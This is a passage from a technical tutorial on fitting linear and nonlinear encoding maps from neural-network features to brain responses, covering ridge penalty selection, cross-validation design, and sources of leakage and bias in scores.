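Judged by correlation alone, a penalty ten thousand times too large does almost no harm in this example. The correlation stays high as the penalty grows because the direction with the most variance accounts for most of the response. If a response depends mostly on low-variance directions, the correlation can fall a long way, and with real noise its limit can be zero or negative.

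### Other linear methods

Principal component regression keeps the largest components (a shrinkage factor of 1) and drops the rest (a factor of 0). Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, compared it with ridge regression on the full feature maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer, for four NSD subjects. Their score is the squared correlation divided by the reliability, which is the square of a noise-corrected correlation. Ridge regression scored 0.56, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.37, and the version with PCA scored 0.52, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.34. Some of the directions that PCA dropped evidently carried useful information.

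Partial least squares, the method in the 2019 version of Brain-Score, uses the responses to build its components. For one target, the weights of the first component are proportional to Xᵀy, the same direction that ridge regression approaches at very large α. The method then removes what this component explains, builds the next from the remainder, and continues up to a fixed number of components, usually 25. With all possible components it is identical to least squares, so the number of components controls regularization, as α does in ridge regression. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) also used 25 components for V1 and V2 neurons.

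Partial least squares with a fixed count of 25 uses the same number of components for noisy and clean neurons, while ridge regression can adapt α to each neuron. This difference seems to matter little for ranking models. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) scored many network layers with both methods and found that they generally ranked the layers in the same order. The rankings agreed even though the ridge regression analysis used 60% of the images for fitting and the partial least squares analysis used 90%.

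The lasso replaces the sum of squared weights in the penalty with the sum of their absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero. Suppose two uncorrelated features, scaled to length 1, have least-squares weights of 3 and 0.4. Ridge regression with α = 1 halves both, to 1.5 and 0.2. The lasso with the same penalty subtracts 0.5 from each and stops at zero, which gives 2.5 and 0. The lasso suits a target that depends on a few features, but a voxel's response pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons and probably depends on many features. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) found in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that sparse regressions of this type predicted human fMRI responses less well than ridge regression.

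The lasso also takes more computation. Ridge regression shares its main computation across voxels, but most lasso algorithms fit one voxel at a time, and an fMRI dataset has about 100,000 voxels.

Wehbe and colleagues compared ridge regression with the elastic net (which mixes the ridge and lasso penalties), a hierarchical Bayesian model, and spatial smoothing. All of them predicted fMRI responses to reading about equally well, and only slightly better than least squares. The experiments used 11 features for 60 stimuli and 8 for 1,355 scans, so least squares was already fairly stable. With thousands of features, the gap between ridge regression and least squares should be much larger.

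### A separate penalty for each group of features

Researchers sometimes combine several sets of features, such as the layers of a network, in one regression. Banded ridge regression gives each set *g* its own penalty:

$$\min_w\ \Big\lVert y-\sum_g X_g w_g\Big\rVert^2+\sum_g \alpha_g\lVert w_g\rVert^2$$

Dividing each feature set by the square root of its penalty and running ordinary ridge regression with α = 1 gives the same predictions as banded ridge, so banded ridge in effect learns the feature scaling from the data. In Bayesian terms, each set has its own prior variance. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) extends this to a separate penalty for every SVD direction, equal to the noise variance divided by that direction's prior variance.

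Using a single penalty for all feature sets puts small sets at a disadvantage. If all features have the same variance and prior, a set of 2,000 features has a thousand times the expected contribution of a set of 2. The small set can make a large contribution only through large weights, which the penalty discourages. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (2024) uses banded ridge regression for this reason.

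Banded ridge regression can also effectively drop a feature set by giving it a very large penalty. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues tested this in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (2022), using 85,483 voxels from a person watching short films and 22 feature sets ranging from motion to the words spoken. Banded ridge regression predicted held-out responses better than ordinary ridge regression did, whether the latter used all the sets together or only the best single set for each voxel. In well-predicted voxels, it used the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.7 sets, compared with 2.4 to 10.3 for ordinary ridge regression on all 22.

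It also outperformed both alternatives on seven layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Features from neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the best layer for a voxel can be only slightly better than the others, and noise can change which layer is best. Fitting all layers jointly avoids having to choose one.

The drawback is that there are too many combinations of penalties to try them all. Trying 21 values for each of seven layers would mean testing 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, combinations. Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead sample combinations at random or improve them step by step with gradient descent.

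### Nonlinear maps

Researchers usually keep the map linear so that the score depends mainly on the features rather than on what the map can compute. A photograph's pixels contain its semantic content, so a flexible enough map could extract that content and predict a high-level visual area from pixels alone. The score would then give little information about whether the features resemble the brain's.

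Small nonlinear networks have not predicted responses better than ridge regression when given good features. Matsuyama and colleagues used several kinds of map to predict NSD responses from the same 512 features per image, taken from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Each number below is a mean correlation on held-out images, not corrected for noise, over the 5,000 voxels that each map predicted best on the fitting images.

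| Map | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 5 | Subject 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.570 | 0.421 |
| Linear, trained by gradient descent | 0.484 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.405 |
| Two-layer nonlinear network | 0.492 | 0.516 | 0.565 | 0.411 |
| Three-layer nonlinear network | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.563 | 0.411 |

No nonlinear network beat ridge regression in any subject. However, a linear map trained by gradient descent (second row) also did worse than ridge regression, and the nonlinear networks, which were trained the same way, mostly did better than that linear map. The nonlinearity may therefore help a little, with weaker training and regularisation hiding the benefit. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) likewise found only a marginal difference between linear and nonlinear maps from CLIP features.

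These features summarise the whole image, and the result changes when the map receives separate features for each position. Adeli and colleagues used DINOv2 features for 31 × 31 = 961 patches. To predict a voxel that responds to faces anywhere in the image, a linear map has to learn to detect a face separately at each position. Their alternative uses attention to score each patch's relevance to a brain region, averages the patch features weighted by those scores, and applies a linear map to the average. Because the scores depend on the image, the map can use information about a face wherever it appears.

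This map scored 0.60, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.42 for the four subjects, against ridge regression's 0.56, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.37. The square roots of these scores are approximate noise-corrected correlations, which rise from 0.75 to 0.77 for the first subject. Most of the improvement was in areas selective for categories such as faces and places. The improvement also appeared with ResNet-50 features, so it does not depend on one network.

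Thobani and colleagues found a different kind of nonlinearity in simulations. They trained several copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights and used ridge regression to predict one copy's activations from another's. The predictions were only moderately accurate in the intermediate layers, even though the copies had the same architecture and training method.

The cause was the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, squeezing negative values towards zero. The copies were almost linearly related before this step. A map that undid the function, applied linear weights and reapplied the function predicted much better than ridge regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million activation patterns did only slightly better than this map. Firing rates are also the output of a nonlinear step, so ridge regression may underestimate how closely a model matches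 recorded neurons. However, the exact function in a real brain is unknown, and an approximate correction helped less in the simulations.

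## Choosing the penalty separately for each voxel or neuron

Researchers choose the penalty α by testing candidate values on left-out images. They can choose one α for all targets or a separate α for each, and the second option is called per-target selection. Noisy targets need larger penalties than clean ones.

### How much the best penalty varies

Suppose a layer has *p* uncorrelated features with variance 1, and the weights are independent with variance τ². The weighted sum of the features then has an expected variance of *p*τ², which is the signal variance. Putting this into the formula for the best penalty, α = σ²/τ², gives

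$$\alpha = p\times\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{signal variance}}$$

With 1,000 features, the best α is 1,000 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1,000 for a target whose response is 50% signal, and 1,000 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19,000 for a target whose response is 5% signal.

Here, signal means the part of the response that a weighted sum of the features can express. Everything else counts as noise, including any part that the images cause but the features miss. If a voxel has a reliability of 36% and a layer captures half of the reliable part, the signal share is 18% and the best α is about 4,600. For a layer that captured all of the reliable part, the best α would be about 1,800. The best α therefore depends on the layer as well as the voxel, so researchers choose it again for every layer.

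When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, like the standardised components in the previous section, a wrong α does not affect the correlation. Real features, however, are correlated. Suppose the 1,000 features vary strongly along 100 directions (variance 5.5 each) and weakly along the other 900 (variance 0.5 each). The variances still add up to 1,000, so the best penalties are the same as before. The table gives the expected noise-corrected correlation after fitting on 9,000 images, assuming the directions are exactly uncorrelated in those images.

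| α | Clean target (50% signal) | Noisy target (5% signal) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4,400 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 19,000 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The noisy target loses 0.10 at the clean target's best penalty, and the clean target loses 0.09 at the noisy target's best penalty. With a compromise penalty of 4,400, the noisy target loses 0.04 and the clean target loses 0.02.

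A shared penalty also depends on which targets share it. Minimising the total squared error over equal numbers of clean and noisy targets gives an α of about 2,600. With nine noisy targets for every clean one, α rises to about 9,500, and the clean targets' score falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Widening a brain region to include more noisy voxels can therefore lower the scores of the clean ones.

### One decomposition for all penalties and targets

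Candidate values of α usually form a logarithmic grid, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with each value a fixed multiple of the one before. This spacing is natural because the shrinkage factor *d*²/(*d*² + α) depends on the ratio of α to *d*².

Trying 20 penalties on 100,000 voxels one at a time would take 2 million ridge regressions. The singular value decomposition from the previous section makes this unnecessary, because it depends only on the features. For one division of the images into fitting and left-out images, the procedure is:

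1. Decompose the feature matrix of the fitting images, X = UDVᵀ.
2. Multiply the responses by Uᵀ, which gives one number per direction and target.
3. For each α, multiply these numbers by *d*/(*d*² + α), then combine them with the left-out images' positions along the directions. This gives predictions for every target at once.
4. Enter the squared errors in a table with one row per α and one column per target.
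5. For separate penalties, take the α with the smallest error in each column. For a shared penalty, average each row and take the α with the smallest average.
6. Compute the final weights from the numbers in step 2, using the chosen α for each target.

With five-fold splitting, steps 1 to 4 run once per fold, and step 5 uses the average of the five tables. The final weights come from a sixth decomposition, computed on all the fitting images. The chosen α can be reused on this larger set because the ratio σ²/τ² does not depend on the number of images. However, if the software divides XᵀX by the number of images, α can't be reused unchanged, because the same value gives a stronger penalty on a larger set.

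### Leave-one-out from a single fit

The most thorough split leaves out one image at a time, which seems to require 9,000 fits for 9,000 images. For ridge regression, one fit is enough. Let *e*ᵢ be the error for image *i* when the map is fitted on all the images. The error that the map would make on image *i* if that image were left out is

$$\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=\sum_j u_{ij}^2\,\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\alpha}$$

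The leverage *h*ᵢ is the change in the predicted response to image *i* when the measured response to that image rises by 1. When the leverage is high, the map largely reproduces the measured response, so the full fit's error for that image is misleadingly small.

In the two-image example from the previous section, the map with α = 1 predicts 2.5 for image A. The measured response is 4, so the error is 1.5. Both images have a leverage of 0.625, so the leave-one-out error for A is 1.5 / (1 − 0.625) = 4. Refitting on image B alone gives the same error. B's response is 0, so all the weights are 0 and the map predicts 0 for A, which is 4 too low.

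Leverage depends on the features and α but not on the responses, so the leverages for each α can be computed once and used for every voxel. If the regression has an intercept, each leverage increases by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of images.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each leverage with the average leverage, which is the effective degrees of freedom (df) divided by *n*:

$$\text{GCV}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\frac{e_i}{1-\text{df}/n}\right)^2$$

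Leave-one-out and generalised cross-validation agree when all images have similar leverage, but differ for images with unusual leverage. If an image has a training error of 0.2 and a leverage of 0.9, its leave-one-out error is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. If the average leverage is 0.5, its error under generalised cross-validation is 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Papers sometimes confuse generalized cross-validation with leave-one-out cross-validation, and so has some software documentation. The scikit-learn 0.8 page for *scikits.learn.linear_model.RidgeCV* describes the default method as "Generalized Cross-Validation, which is a form of efficient Leave-One-Out cross-validation". The current page describes it only as efficient leave-one-out, but the setting that controls it is still named `gcv_mode`.

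### What separate penalties cost

Separate penalties change only steps 5 and 6. For 100,000 voxels and 20 penalties, the table of errors has 2 million entries and takes up 8 megabytes. With shared or separate penalties, the weights for 7,894 features take up about 3.2 gigabytes, and computing them requires the same large matrix multiplication. The extra work is finding the smallest entry in each column and scaling each target's numbers by its own factors.

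Sharing one matrix decomposition across all voxels makes ridge regression much faster. Ahmadi, Bellec and Glatard (2024), in *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding*, measured the saving on fMRI recordings of six people watching the television series *Friends*. Each person has 69,202 scans of roughly 265,000 voxels, and each scan is paired with 16,384 features from VGG-16. In a test with 1,000 scans and 2,000 voxels, repeating the decomposition for every voxel took about 1,000 seconds on eight machines, while sharing it took about one second on a single machine. Both timings use one α for all voxels, so the claim that separate penalties add little computation rests on counting operations, not on these measurements.

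Ahmadi and colleagues also divided about 265,000 voxels into batches, one per machine, so that each machine computed only one set of decompositions. With eight machines and 32 threads on each, this was up to 33 times as fast as a single thread on one machine. Their published algorithm selects one α for each batch, so a voxel's penalty can depend on the number of machines. Selecting α separately for each target avoids this problem.

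They choose α by leave-one-out, which is risky for films. The scans are 1.5 seconds apart, and each scan's features describe the preceding six seconds. The fMRI signal also changes slowly, so the scans just before and after the one left out share much of its noise as well as its features. A map that fits noise can then seem to predict well, so leave-one-out favours penalties that are too small. The problem is much smaller in experiments with separate pictures and one averaged response per picture.

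### Ridge software

The most widely used implementation is in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python. The current documentation of scikit-learn's *RidgeCV* lists defaults that suit brain data poorly:

- The candidate penalties are 0.1, 1 and 10.
- `alpha_per_target`, the option for separate penalties, is off, so all targets share one α.
- The method is leave-one-out, and the selection criterion is mean squared error. If the user asks for k-fold splitting, the criterion changes to R².

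In scikit-learn 1.5, RidgeCV raises an error if a user combines `alpha_per_target` with k-fold splitting, so a researcher who wants separate penalties has to use leave-one-out. The documentation page doesn't state this limit, though it gives the same limit for the option that stores the errors for every α. Aw and colleagues presumably used leave-one-out for BabyZWM, since they used RidgeCV with separate penalties.

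Choosing α by R² instead of squared error matters mainly when targets share a penalty. For one target and one set of left-out images, R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by a constant, so both criteria pick the same α. Across targets, squared error gives more weight to targets with larger response variance, while R² weights all targets equally. If one voxel's responses have 100 times the variance of another's, the first voxel largely determines the α that minimises squared error. Standardising the responses removes most of this difference.

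Dupré la Tour and colleagues released Himalaya, a library designed for fMRI, with their work on banded ridge regression. It chooses a separate penalty for each target by default, using k-fold splitting, and runs on graphics processors. It also fits banded ridge regression, which scikit-learn does not offer directly.

Rokem and Kay's fractional ridge regression replaces the grid of penalties with a grid of fractions. For each fraction γ, the software finds the α that makes the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squared weights) γ times its least-squares length. In the previous section's example with three directions, the least-squares weights 0.50, 1.58 and 5.00 have a length of 5.27. The ridge weights at α = 10 have a length of 1.02, so γ is 0.19. An α of about 1.3 would give half the least-squares length (γ = 0.5).

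The advantage is that γ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the number or scale of the features. In the example with 1,000 features, the best penalties of 1,000 and 19,000 correspond to fractions of 0.83 and 0.22, so an evenly spaced grid of fractions covers both targets. Researchers still have to choose γ on images left out of the fit. The grid also has to include fractions close to 0 for targets with almost no signal.

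### Separate and shared penalties in recent studies

Recent studies differ widely in their grids and in how many targets share a penalty.

| Study | Penalties tried | Ratio between neighbours | One penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extremely coarse learning objectives* | 20, from 10² to 10⁸ | 2.1 | voxel |
| Leutenegger | 29, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ | 3.2 | voxel and outer fold |
| Passi and colleagues | 10, from 1 to 10¹⁰ | 12.9 | participant |
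| Shah and colleagues | 6, from 0.1 to 10⁴ | 10 | model and participant |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | 11, from 0.1 to 1,200 | uneven | participant |

*Extremely coarse learning objectives* trained networks to sort images into as few as two broad classes and compared them with the visual cortex. Its ridge analysis of NSD used Himalaya with five folds and squared error. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), from the same laboratory, used the same dataset in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*. Their network learns its features from the main directions of variation in natural images, without labels. They used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose the α with the best average performance over all of a participant's voxels. Because the networks also differ, comparing the two papers' scores does not show how much the choice of penalty matters.

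Wehbe and colleagues compared the two approaches in their reading experiments and found that a separate penalty for each voxel improved both the prediction of responses and the identification of the stimulus from them. Their regressions had at most 11 features, so the size of that gain would not carry over to a layer with thousands. The chosen penalties were small in voxels where the model identified the stimulus accurately and large elsewhere, so a map of α showed which regions responded to the features.

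The case for sharing a penalty across targets is that the choice for a single target is noisy. Suppose the noisy target in the example has maps fitted on 9,000 images with penalties of 4,400 and 19,000. The larger penalty is better, but it lowers the expected squared error by only 1.3% of the response variance. If a researcher compares the two maps on just 180 other images, the worse map has the lower error about one time in five. With leave-one-out on all 9,000 images, this almost never happens. Choosing a shared penalty averages the errors of thousands of voxels, which removes most of this chance variation even when there are few images. However, the voxels share some noise, so averaging helps less than it would if their noise were independent.

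When the images used to choose α are separate from those used for scoring, mistakes in per-target selection lower the score rather than inflate it, because the map gets a worse penalty. Per-target selection is therefore the better default for NSD, which has about 9,000 images per person, while a shared penalty is easier to defend with only a few hundred images. An intermediate option is to share α among voxels of similar reliability.

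### Optima at the edge of the grid

If the best penalty on the grid is the largest or smallest one, the true best value may lie outside the grid. The formula at the start of this section gives a rough guide to the range. A grid from *p*/10 to 1,000*p* covers signal shares from 91% down to 0.1%. That is 100 to 1 million for 1,000 standardised features, and about 3,300 to 33 million for 32,768 features. The grid in *Extremely coarse learning objectives* covers both ranges.

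By the same formula, the largest default penalty in scikit-learn, 10, suits a target with 99% signal if the layer has 1,000 features. In the example, the noisy target scores 0.57 with this penalty, when it could have scored 0.70. The loss would be worse with more features than images, because a penalty that small lets the map reproduce the noise almost exactly. The largest penalty that Ahmadi and colleagues tried, 1,200, would suit a target with 93% signal if their 16,384 features had variance 1. Their best correlations were about 0.5, so the signal share was far lower. They had over four times as many scans as features, so the small penalty probably lowered their scores only a little, and it would not affect their timings.

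A narrow grid of penalties can also distort comparisons between models. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested whether vision-language models whose image features predict the brain better are harder to talk out of a correct answer about a picture. They scored 12 models on NSD responses, with penalties up to 10,000, and the average correlations ranged only from 0.351 to 0.416. A penalty of 10,000 is best for a target with 9% signal if the layer has 1,000 standardised features, and for a target with 29% signal if it has 4,000. If noisier voxels needed larger penalties, the limit would have lowered the scores of models with wide layers more than those of models with narrow ones.

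Selecting a penalty at the edge of the grid is not always a problem. If the features cannot predict a voxel at all, its best penalty is infinite, so cross-validation should select the largest one in the grid. The predictions then shrink almost to the mean response in the fitting images, which is slightly lower whenever the held-out images have higher responses than average. Pooling the predictions from all outer folds therefore gives a negative correlation. In Leutenegger's data, a model that predicted only this mean scored −0.092.

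Selecting the lowest penalty in the grid is often harmless when there are fewer features than images. Every penalty far below the smallest *d*² gives practically the same predictions, so the error curve is flat there. Leutenegger's plan originally required the analysis to stop if a reliable voxel selected the lowest value, which happened in the pilot run. The final version instead extends the grid from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻⁹ for each such voxel and checks whether the error falls by at least 0.1%. In the main analysis, 26 of more than a million selections were at the lowest value, and extending the grid never lowered the error by more than 0.006%. When there are more features than images, a flat error curve at the bottom of the grid is less reassuring, because the regression fits the noise there.

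### Selecting by correlation

Correlation on the left-out images can be a poor criterion for choosing α, even though the final score is a correlation, because α mostly controls the scale of the predictions, which does not affect correlation. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, α changes only the scale, so rounding errors decide which α has the highest correlation. Squared error still has a clear minimum in this case, at α = 1,000 for the clean target and α = 19,000 for the noisy one.

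Leutenegger tested both criteria in simulations with the dimensions of the THINGS-fMRI analysis. When α was selected by correlation, a substantial share of the values chosen for reliable voxels were the lowest in the grid. This happened in every simulated population with reliable voxels, regardless of signal strength. Selecting by squared error never chose the lowest value for these voxels. Leutenegger therefore chose α by squared error and reported the correlation.

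Selecting α by squared error can lose a little accuracy, because the α with the lowest error may not give the highest correlation for every voxel. In the 1,000-feature example it loses nothing on average, because the same penalty is best for both. Selecting by correlation is riskier. It may do little harm with 32 features and hundreds of images, where the lowest penalties hardly change the predictions. With thousands of features, the correlation curve has a flat part, so the selected penalty can be thousands of times too small or too large. The resulting weights and R² values then mean little, even if the correlation on the left-out images looks good.

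## Splitting the images for fitting, tuning and testing

A map with thousands of features can fit noise, so only its accuracy on images it was not fitted to counts as evidence. Dupré la Tour and colleagues score every map on a separate test set. The images used to choose α and the model layer must also be separate from the test images.

### Fixed test sets and k-fold splitting

The simplest design sets aside one group of images only for scoring. NSD's 1,000 shared images are a natural test set for this design. Passi and colleagues fit their maps on about 9,000 images per person and test them on about 1,000. The test set differs between papers. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023), which reconstructs pictures from the brain activity of four of the subjects, tests on 982 images. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* uses 907 for analyses that require images all eight people saw at least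 once.

A fixed test set can contain images shown several times, so that the responses can be averaged to reduce noise. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* averages the three presentations of each test image but fits on 24,980 single presentations. However, the test set is small, so its scores are less precise. For *N* independent images, the standard error of a correlation *r* is roughly (1 − *r*²)/√*N*. For a true correlation of 0.45, this is 0.025 with 1,000 test images and 0.08 with the 100 test images of THINGS-fMRI or TVSD.

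K-fold splitting divides the images into K equal groups and holds out each group in turn, so every image is used for testing. Aw and colleagues use ten folds. With 10,000 images, the standard error in the same example falls to 0.008. All models should use the same folds, so that differences between their scores do not come from how the images were divided.

The K scores are not independent. In ten-fold splitting, any two fitting sets share eight ninths of their images, so the spread of the ten scores does not reliably measure the uncertainty of their average. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* instead draws the test images at random with replacement 1,000 times and recomputes the correlations from the same predictions. This captures the uncertainty from the choice of test images but not from the choice of fitting images.

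### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation scores the model on outer folds and chooses α using inner folds within each outer fitting set. The version below also chooses the model layer.

```
for each outer fold:
    test = images in this fold
    fit  = all other images

    for each inner fold of fit:
        tune = images in this inner fold
        base = rest of fit
        for each layer:
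            get feature means and SDs from base
            standardise base and tune with them
            for each α:
                fit the map on base and predict tune
                add the squared errors to error[layer, α, target]

    for each layer and target:
        choose the α with the smallest error
    for each brain area:
        choose the layer with the smallest average error

    get feature means and SDs from fit
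    standardise fit and test with them
    refit on fit with the chosen layer and α
    predict test and store the predictions

compare the stored predictions with the measured responses
```

Leutenegger uses eight outer and five inner folds on the 720 THINGS-fMRI images, with the layer fixed in advance. Each outer fold has 90 test images and 630 fitting images. Each inner fold holds out 126 of the 630 and fits on the other 504. For one feature matrix, this requires 8 × (5 + 1) = 48 matrix decompositions, regardless of the number of voxels.

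The α chosen for a voxel and the layer chosen for an area can differ between outer folds. The final score therefore evaluates the whole procedure, including these choices, rather than a single map or layer. A researcher who wants a single layer for each area can choose it once on separate images. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* splits each person's non-shared NSD images 80/20, fits every candidate layer on the 80%, and averages its scores on the other 20% over voxels and people. It then refits the best layer on all the non-shared images, with a new search for α, and predicts the shared images once.

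### Choosing layers and penalties on the test images

Published tables often give the score of a model's best layer, as the BabyZWM table does. If the researcher picked that layer by its test score, the choice partly reflects luck on the test images.

The resulting inflation can be estimated for a model with 12 layers that predict a voxel equally well, with a true correlation of 0.45, and a test set of 1,000 images. Each layer's score then has a standard error of about 0.025. If the scores were independent, the highest would lie on average 1.63 standard errors above the true correlation. But all layers are scored on the same images and the same noisy responses, so their errors are similar. If the errors correlate at 0.9 between layers, the best layer's score is too high by about 1.63 × 0.025 × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.013. With 100 test images, the excess is about 0.04.

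After division by a noise ceiling of 0.60, an excess of 0.013 becomes 0.02, which is twice the gap between BabyZWM and its rival in the higher visual areas. Averaging over voxels does not remove the excess if the best layer is chosen separately for each voxel, because the choice inflates every voxel's score. Choosing one layer for a whole area reduces the excess, because much of the chance variation averages out across voxels before the choice. The excess is also larger for a model with 24 candidate layers than for one with six. Passi and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting the scores across the depth of each network.

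Choosing α on the test images inflates the score in the same way. The inflation is usually smaller, because neighbouring values of α give almost identical predictions. It is largest for noisy voxels, whose predictions change most with α, and it favours the model with the longer list of candidate values.

Choosing voxels by how well the model predicts them on the test images is another version of the same error. Leutenegger selects THINGS-fMRI voxels by their reliability on the 100 repeated images, which are separate from the 720 used for prediction. Reliability does not depend on any model, so this selection cannot favour one network over another.

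### Computing normalisation before the split

Standardising the features on all images before splitting them lets the test images influence the fitting set. With 9,000 fitting and 1,000 test images, the effect is tiny, because including the test images typically changes a feature's mean by only 0.003 standard deviations and no test responses are involved. Researchers should still compute the means and standard deviations from the fitting images, because doing so takes almost no extra work and the effect is larger in small datasets. The tutorial by Dupré la Tour and colleagues makes standardisation a step of the regression pipeline, so the software recomputes it for each fitting set.

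Some networks contain normalisation layers that rescale activations with stored means and variances. For most of its networks, *Extremely coarse learning objectives* recomputes these values on images from the brain dataset, excluding the images used for reporting.

Any step that uses the responses is much more dangerous. Suppose a researcher has 720 images and 10,000 features of pure noise, and keeps the features that correlate best with a voxel's responses over all 720 images. The best one will have a correlation of about 0.15 by chance. If the researcher splits the images only after this selection, the correlation is also present in the test folds, and the noise appears to predict the voxel's responses. The researcher therefore has to repeat the selection within each fitting set, using only the images in that set.

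### Repeated images on both sides of the split

NSD subjects saw most images up to three times. If a researcher assigns individual presentations to ten folds at random, the fitting set will contain another presentation of the same image for about 99% of test presentations.

A map can then predict a response without using the content of the image. Suppose the feature matrix has one column per image, with a 1 in the rows for that image and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression sets each column's weight to a shrunken average of the responses to the other presentations of that image. A typical NSD voxel has a reliability of 36% when averaged over three presentations, which implies about 16% for one presentation and 27% for the average of two. The prediction would correlate with the response to the held-out presentation at √(0.16 × 0.27) = 0.21. The noise ceiling for a single presentation is √0.16 = 0.40,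 so these features would get a noise-corrected correlation of about 0.52.

This leak can also raise the scores of real features. When a layer has more features than there are images, the regression can fit almost every image separately, so wider layers gain more. To prevent this, the researcher either averages the repeats before splitting or keeps all presentations of an image in the same fold.

### Similar images and shared categories

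Different photographs can also be very similar. NSD's pictures come from a database of everyday scenes with a limited range of subjects, and the 982 test images in *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* include more than a dozen zebras. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) represented each NSD image by the CLIP features of its captions and found about 40 clusters, most of which could be described in one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The fitting and test images mostly fell into the same clusters. Using a measure of perceptual similarity, they also found that many test images closely matched fitting images in layout as well as subject.

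The similarity matters because a ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the responses to the fitting images, with larger weights for images whose features resemble those of the test image. The predicted response to a zebra depends heavily on the measured responses to other zebras. A model can therefore score well in a high-level area just by separating the 40 or so clusters, even if its features capture none of the differences within them.

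Shirakawa and colleagues measured what happens when a cluster is missing from the fitting set, though they predicted CLIP features from brain activity rather than the reverse. They divided the NSD images into 40 clusters and predicted each cluster from a map fitted without it. A control map used the same number of fitting images but did not exclude the test cluster. They counted a prediction as correct if it was closest to the average features of the image's own cluster. Without the test cluster in the fitting set, accuracy fell substantially for every cluster and was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected by chance. The predictions had moved into clusters that were in the fitting set.

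Shirakawa and colleagues also used a looser measure, checking whether the predicted features were closer to the correct test image than to another test image chosen at random. This accuracy often stayed above the 50% expected by chance even when the cluster was missing, which hid the failure. A correlation across all test images may hide it too, because a map that gets only the broad differences right can still score well.

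These results do not carry over directly to neural predictivity, because a decoding map has to produce the features of an unseen category, while an encoding map receives those features and has to produce one response per voxel, which generalises more easily. Scoring on similar images is also legitimate if the claim is only that the model predicts responses to new pictures of the same kind, but it is a mistake to present the score as evidence about pictures in general.

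The fitting sets of THINGS-fMRI and TVSD have 12 pictures per concept. If they are split randomly into ten folds, a held-out picture of an aardvark has about ten other aardvark pictures in the folds used for fitting. Placing all pictures of a concept in the same fold removes this overlap. Leutenegger's 720 images include only one picture per concept, so any split keeps the concepts separate.

### Neighbouring trials and slow noise

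Responses measured close together in time share slow fMRI noise, so leave-one-out is risky for films. Random k-fold splitting has the same problem when neighbouring trials have similar features.

The clearest measurements come from studies of language, where successive sentences share a topic and the features change slowly. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* scored the layers of GPT2-XL, a language model, on fMRI data from two reading experiments, using both shuffled splits and contiguous ones, which hold out whole blocks of neighbouring trials. With contiguous splits the middle layers predicted best, but with shuffled splits the pattern reversed. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so the layer that scored best with shuffled splits would be among the worst with the stricter contiguous ones.

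The same study built features with no linguistic content. They encode only that sentences near each other in a passage are similar and that sentences from different passages are unrelated. These features scored extremely well with shuffled splits. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for fitting maps from language models to the brain, also found much higher scores with shuffled folds than with contiguous ones in two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Removing the samples at the boundaries between blocks lowered the scores further.

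Experiments with photographs usually show them in random order, which prevents most of this leak but may not remove it entirely. The average brightness or content of a run of 72 pictures can differ by chance from that of other runs, so a map with many features can pick up some of the run's noise.

Leutenegger tested this in one THINGS-fMRI subject by keeping whole runs together, with two runs in each outer fold. The correlations of all 30 trained and untrained networks fell, by about 0.05 on average, which is a large drop given that the best network scores only 0.126 in that subject. However, the comparison between networks hardly changed. At a 4×4 grid, the untrained network scored 0.051 below the trained one with random folds and 0.048 below it with whole runs.

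Less leakage is only one possible cause of the drop. The run-based version had five outer folds instead of eight, so each map was fitted on 576 images instead of 630. The score was also a single correlation over the predictions from all folds, which lowers the score more when the average response differs between folds, as it does when each fold consists of whole runs.

### Averaging over folds or pooling the predictions

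After k-fold splitting, the correlation for a target can be computed in two ways. The fold-wise version computes a correlation within each fold and averages the k results. The pooled version puts all the held-out predictions into one list and computes a single correlation.

Pooling has a negative bias. Suppose a map has learned nothing and predicts the mean response of its fitting images. If three images have responses 0, 3 and 6, and each is left out in turn, the predictions are 4.5, 3 and 1.5. Removing a large value lowers the mean of the rest, so the largest response gets the smallest prediction and the correlation between predictions and responses is exactly −1.

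The general case follows from a short calculation. Let there be *N* images in K folds of equal size, with overall mean ȳ and mean ȳₖ in fold *k*. The mean of the images outside fold *k* is

$$m_k=\bar y-\frac{\bar y_k-\bar y}{K-1}.$$

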